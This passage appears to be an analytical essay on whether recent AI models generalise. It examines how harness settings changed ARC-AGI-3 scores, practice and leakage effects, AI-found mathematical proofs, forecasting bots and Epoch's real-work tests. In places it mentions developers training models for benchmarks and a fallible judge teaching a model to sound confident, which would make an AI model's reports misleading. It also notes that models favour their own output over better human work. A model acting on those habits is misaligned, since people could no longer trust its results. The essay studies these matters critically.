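OpenAI blamed the standard harness for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single screen takes up at least 4,096 characters (64 × 64), so the model had access to at most 42 screens, while a person needs about 50 actions to complete one late level in the public game vc33.

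OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and use compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. These two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Chollet thought that was still a fair test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objected to harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them.

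His distinction is sensible, because remembering one's own reasoning is not a hint about the game, and the human testers could remember theirs. A harness designed around particular games is different. The technical report describes one that researchers at Duke University developed using three public games. On two other games, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The designers concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games, though the tr87 result shows that this one did to some extent.

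Astra's results show how much memory matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with OpenAI's harness. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because that harness discards private reasoning but keeps the model's replies. A model that reasons in its replies can therefore still read that reasoning on the next turn.

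The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. With OpenAI's, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol scored 38.3%, though Sol's 38.3% is for the public games and comes from OpenAI's own test. Astra is far ahead with either harness, so the harness explains much of Astra's final gain toward 100% but not most of the improvement since July.

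### Practice on similar games

A better model may not be better at coping with unfamiliar games. OpenAI may have trained Astra on thousands of games like the ones in the test. A reader commenting on Alberto's article argues that models always beat such tests this way, and that accumulating experience defeats the tests' purpose. The technical report also lists training on similar games as a way to raise scores without making a model more general.

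The games have the same screen size and controls and come from the same design studio, and nearly all of them start with an easy level that teaches the basics. A model trained on other games of this type could therefore learn to try each key once, look for a target picture, and check its first theory of the rules before relying on it. The human testers had not practised on games of this type, although many had presumably played other video games.

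Astra's results elsewhere were also uneven. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra came first on the research group Epoch AI's index of more than 50 tests, but only equalled GPT-5.6 Sol on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of knowledge, programming and reading. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI had trained Astra specifically for games, but also if Astra had become better at exploring, which a test of knowledge would not detect.

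To limit the advantage of practice, the designers tried to make the private games different from the public ones and from existing video games. They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar. This check would detect two games with the same rules, but not habits of exploration that help in all the games.

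Leaks are another possibility, because ARC Prize has to send the private games to the companies' servers. The companies have agreed not to keep the data, but ARC Prize accepts in its testing policy that some leakage may occur over time. It checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and private games. The results are hard to interpret, because the technical report describes the private games as harder, while the testing policy describes the public ones as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games.

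Smaller and cheaper models provide some evidence about how far practice carries over:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are almost equal on the grid puzzles, but Sonnet scores about 28 times as high on the games. Different harnesses may account for part of this gap. Even so, a model can do well on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar and fail almost completely when the format changes. Either the model had trained on similar puzzles, or the games require abilities that the puzzles don't, such as exploring and remembering what happened.

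The table also suggests that training on similar games is not enough by itself. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 nine days after Sonnet 5.5. We don't know whether it trained both models on such games, but if it did, Haiku, the smaller model, gained very little. The simplest reading of all these results is that the best models improved considerably at learning new games and that practice on similar ones probably helped.

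### Video games made for people

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues made the stronger claim that a language model meets "almost certain failure" in a game it has not seen before, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. Good evidence supported this in 2025. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), for example, reports that most models failed at most of its games, even very small ones.

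The claim no longer holds for every kind of game. Astra finished nearly all of the private ARC-AGI-3 games, which it had not seen before unless they leaked. GPT-5.6 Sol had already beaten a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. OpenAI cites a demonstration of this by the researcher Ethan Mollick.

But the Slay the Spire 2 result is weak evidence about unfamiliar games. It was a single success, and the game is a sequel, so the model had probably read a great deal about the original. Like the programming problems discussed earlier, the game was new but of a familiar type. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are much simpler but contain no text and resemble no existing game.

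Togelius and colleagues propose a harder test, in which a model would have to play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store without having trained on them, and with only as much playing time as a person needs. They say nobody is seriously attempting this. Many of these games require quick reactions, take dozens of hours or have no clear goal, whereas people typically finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in about eight minutes. Google DeepMind says its SIMA 2 system can play some 3D games it was not trained on, but that is far from the proposed test.

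### Does reasoning depend on knowledge?

In spring 2026, ARC-AGI's designers still argued that reasoning models depend on knowledge of a field, and wrote that the latest models had "limited ability to cover novel domains". According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI.

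He kept to this in September. Pixel Magazine reports that he said progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and that he now expected AGI sooner. ARC Prize described Astra as a step change in what leading models can do and as meaningful progress towards generalisation. But it did not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

The claim about knowledge is now hard to assess because OpenAI has not published Astra's training data. It is wrong if Astra had little practice with such games, since Astra then reasoned well in a field it knew little about, but it may be right if OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of them. The claim also has the same weakness as Marcus's "far enough", since no result can refute it unless someone measures how much a model knows about a field before the test.

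The contrast with people is doubtful too. Togelius and colleagues think people learn games quickly because they have spent years handling objects and learning everyday concepts, and because designers tailor games to human common sense. If so, human reasoning also depends on knowledge, though this knowledge is useful almost everywhere. Chollet's puzzles also require such knowledge, namely the core knowledge of a four-year-old.

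In any case, ARC-AGI-3 could test only part of the claim. A program can check whether a player has won a level, so the games meet the designers' condition that answers must be checkable. They provide no evidence about fields where answers can't be checked. Marcus suspects that Astra, like other recent models, will perform best where checking is possible. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which would be much harder to score.

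## Open mathematical problems, forecasts and professional work

ARC Prize has to keep its games secret because published games can end up in a model's training data. An unsolved mathematical problem can be public for decades and still be a fair test, since there is no solution to leak. But someone has to check that it really is unsolved. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

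In 2026, AI models began to solve well-known problems that nobody had solved before.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. On a grid of whole numbers, each point far enough from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions. If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, each of these points has 16 others exactly one unit away. The prime factors of 65, 5 and 13, are each one more than a multiple of 4. Multiplying 65 by another such prime, 17, doubles the 16 to 32 but requires a larger grid. Erdős used this method to show that the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that it can never grow as fast as n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero.

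In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The points of a grid can stand for numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős used more and more primes in this number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used a sequence of ever larger number systems. Each system forms a grid in a higher dimension, which the construction flattens onto the plane. Every extra dimension multiplies the number of points and the number of neighbours at distance one by roughly constant factors, so the number of neighbours grows as a fixed power of n. In the mathematicians' simplified version, ε is about 6 × 10^−38, which is still large enough to refute the conjecture.

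The model produced the proof in one attempt. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result. Alon and eight other mathematicians then shortened the argument, and one of them, Will Sawin, raised ε to 0.014, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a translation of the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The translation assumes only two older theorems without proof.

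The model's construction is probably best described as a new combination of known tools, which experts had good reasons not to try. Most of the tools were already in the literature, and Bloom calls the construction a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own. Arul Shankar credited the model with original ideas, but Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the nine mathematicians would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had asked them to look for one. Hardly anyone was looking for one, because most experts believed Erdős's conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried something similar, but avoided number systems of growing size because they are hard to control. Sawin explains that any single number system gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggested that changing the system would help.

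### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only polynomials such as x²y + 3z. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, the map is reversible, so two different inputs never give the same output. When each list has only one number, this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with the same slope everywhere is a straight line.

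In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same point. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with suggesting the problem. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a second proof checker, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

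Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Some insight or learned intuition must therefore have narrowed the search, but the formula doesn't show what it was. Mathew said that one can check the answer but would also like to be able to tell a story about it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which terms appear in the formula, but not their coefficients. This makes the counterexample weak evidence about whether AI has new ideas, since an AI can find a correct answer without having a new idea.

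### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the standard computer science problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps. Assuming ETH, researchers have shown that many other problems are hard too.

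On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had refuted it. Lance Fortnow gives the running time on his blog, Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a smaller factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes at most

2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

steps, for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. It shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10^100 variables, so nobody should expect faster software soon.

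People contributed mainly after the proof was found. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, and OpenAI had asked Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, to study its proof with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo told AFP he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof.

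Anthropic dates its model's discovery of the core algorithm to October 16, ten days before OpenAI announced its own. Two models found a refutation independently, and people quickly simplified it, which suggests that existing methods could produce it once somebody seriously tried. We should be careful with this argument because, as Tsimerman remarked about the unit distance problem, it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

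### How far from known mathematics?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, another of Alon's co-authors, has proposed a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Imagine giving an expert hints, written as compactly as possible, until the expert can work out the rest. If the hints take up k bits and the remaining work takes time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possible hints in turn. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be "look for a counterexample", which takes only one bit (though Gowers would count it as more, because it is so surprising). He guessed that the whole list would be fairly short. He thought that the closely related distinct distances problem, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz mostly solved, would have needed a much longer one.

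The measure is informal and depends on what experts already know, but it defines distance from familiar material, which Marcus's phrase "far enough" does not. It also shows the limits of brute force. A system that can try a thousand times as many ideas as a person can replace only about ten more bits of hints, since 2^10 is 1,024. If AI proofs began to need long lists of hints, brute force could not explain them.

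By late summer, that had not clearly happened. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) argued that the results so far were either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques, and that no AI had developed a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 21% were counterexamples. One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even finding a good approximate solution is intractable. Proofs in this area depend on special codes for representing information. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, wrote to her husband that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*,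 2026).

This is the best evidence here that a model can do more than recombine known ideas. But it is one expert's first reaction, given on the day of the release, and Moshkovitz still suspects that a more natural proof exists. An unfamiliar code is also a smaller advance than a new theory that other mathematicians can build on.

### Marcus's objection

The day after the October release, Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the system's procedure, architecture, training or failure rate. He concluded that outsiders had no idea whether its ability would carry over to anything outside mathematics. He wrote that it might just be a clever use of Lean and artificially generated training data.

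OpenAI had disclosed some of this. It gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 groups of results correspond to a success rate of about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which would be about 6% of the problems it tried. OpenAI had reported 45% in an earlier announcement, so the success rate evidently depends a lot on which problems it chooses.

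Nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line of the prompt that told the model to solve each problem even if it was "open". OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

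Marcus was right about the training, which remains secret. Outsiders also don't know how often the model wrote a convincing proof that was wrong. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, but those are only the errors that remained after its own checks. Wood made a similar complaint in May, when she noted that the unit distance proof doesn't show how often an AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. A checker can catch such mistakes in mathematics, so a high rate of them does little harm there, but it would matter much more in law or medicine.

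Still, full disclosure of how OpenAI had trained the model would not have answered Marcus's main question, which was whether its ability is general. Answering that would require testing the model on something other than mathematics.

### What a checker makes possible

Five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of school word problems, while a group of children aged nine to 12 scored 60%. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes the progress since then partly to mathematical answers being right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes.

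A checker helps in two ways. During training, developers can give a model millions of problems, including ones that no person has solved, and reward the attempts that pass. When people use the model, they can run it many times and keep only what passes. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^500), and the checker will pick out the proof.

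Now replace the checker with a judge who is right 60% of the time, about good and bad attempts alike. The judge accepts 60% of the good attempts and 40% of the bad ones. Because bad attempts are 99 times as common, only 1.5% of the accepted ones are good:

(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 0.015

Such a judge is almost useless for choosing an answer and is also a poor source of rewards. With enough data, training can average out a judge's random mistakes but not its consistent ones. If the judge tends to prefer confident writing, the model will learn to write confidently.

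A checker also stops small errors from adding up, as they did in Tower of Hanoi. In July, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible text. Roytburg added that people would lose this advantage over AI once language models were combined with Lean. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz reports that the Lean proof originally had 17.4 million lines, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. No model could have written the original version correctly without a checker to catch its mistakes along the way.

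So a theorem can be new even when most of the work behind it is familiar. The model has practised the individual steps, such as trying a construction or checking a special case, on a huge number of other problems. It combines them in a new order, and a checker makes it easy to try many orders. This resembles the theoretical results on chains of thought described earlier, in which a model could handle a new task if every step was of a familiar kind.

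Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize*, written soon after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, predicted that reasoning models would become superhuman at tasks with verifiable answers and improve in many other fields. The prediction about verifiable tasks has held up well in mathematics. Testing whether the models also improve in other fields requires tasks without a quick, reliable checker.

### Forecasts

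Forecasting is a good intermediate case. The events happen after a model's training, so their outcomes can't be in its data. Forecasts can also be checked, but only after a delay.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares professional forecasters with bots built on language models. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points.

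The world changes constantly, so every forecast involves some distribution shift. The bots evidently coped with ordinary shift about as well as professionals did. But the questions are new only in the way that a new programming problem of a familiar type is new. A question about next month's interest rates resembles hundreds of earlier ones, and a forecaster can often do well by estimating how often such events usually happen. Average performance over many questions is also weak evidence of how well the bots predict rare shocks, which professionals find hard to predict too.

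Developers can also give a model practice at forecasting without waiting for events to happen. They can take a model whose training data end in 2024, ask it about events in 2025, and score the answers immediately. If developers have trained models this way, the progress in forecasting would partly have the same cause as the progress in mathematics.

### Work without an answer key

Most professional work has no such scoring rule. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre, so a model can be useful without meeting the employee standard.

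The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks but are 17 points apart here. Most image classifiers with equal scores on the old ImageNet test also had nearly equal scores on the new one. Benchmarks seem to predict performance on this kind of work less well than the old ImageNet test predicted scores on the new one, possibly because developers train their models for the benchmarks.

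Epoch's description of the failures is more informative than the scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference would judge its own attempts poorly, so giving it more attempts would not help much.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement directly. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the model has to choose the one that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026), two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

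On only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Even the best result is therefore only borderline evidence of skill, and the scores are too imprecise to show that newer models have become worse. But the 17-point gap between the best model and people is probably real. The human score suggests that experts often disagree, so we should not expect any model to get close to 100%.

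### Distribution shift or weak feedback?

Distribution shift could explain these gaps. Epoch's tasks come from inside one organisation, and a model may never have encountered anything quite like them. Employees also know things that a prompt may leave out, such as what their colleagues did last month and what the results are for. (That would be missing information, which is a different problem from an unfamiliar input.)

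Distribution shift is a less convincing explanation for TASTE. The internet contains a lot of writing about AI safety, including criticism of research proposals, so the models should be familiar with the material. By contrast, ARC-AGI-3 used unfamiliar games with clear rules for winning, and GPT-6 Astra did far better there. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games, but it suggests that whether a program can check the answers matters at least as much as whether the material is familiar.

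Mathematics provides a better comparison because the subject stays the same. Moshkovitz found that the Unique Games paper was too badly written for her to read without AI help and that its citations were often irrelevant, yet Lean accepted the proof. Wood had similarly found that the unit distance paper did not cite closely related work. Buzzard said in July that when people ask machines for new research questions, the results are boring, obviously true or obviously false. The training data certainly include many well-written papers and good questions, but developers lack a program that can tell a clear explanation from a confusing one, or an interesting question from a dull one.

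There is some evidence that a correct formal proof does not guarantee a correct explanation. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, did not match the accompanying Lean proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

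Weak feedback and distribution shift partly overlap as explanations. If developers reward only checkable work, a model will have seen proposals judged in pretraining but won't have practised judging them in reinforcement learning. Showing a model several finished pieces of Epoch's past work could help to tell the two explanations apart. In the studies of small models, a few dozen new examples were sometimes enough to fix a failure on an unfamiliar combination, so if unfamiliarity is the main problem at Epoch, the examples should close much of the gap. If the main problem is that the model can't tell good work from bad, the examples should improve the format and style of its reports more than the choice of findings.

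People often get weak feedback too. A researcher may wait years to learn whether a proposal was good, and will see the outcomes of far fewer projects than the number of mathematics problems a model can attempt in a day. Yet people do better on TASTE. Weak feedback may explain why today's training methods produce poor judgement, but not how people learn to judge research from so few examples.
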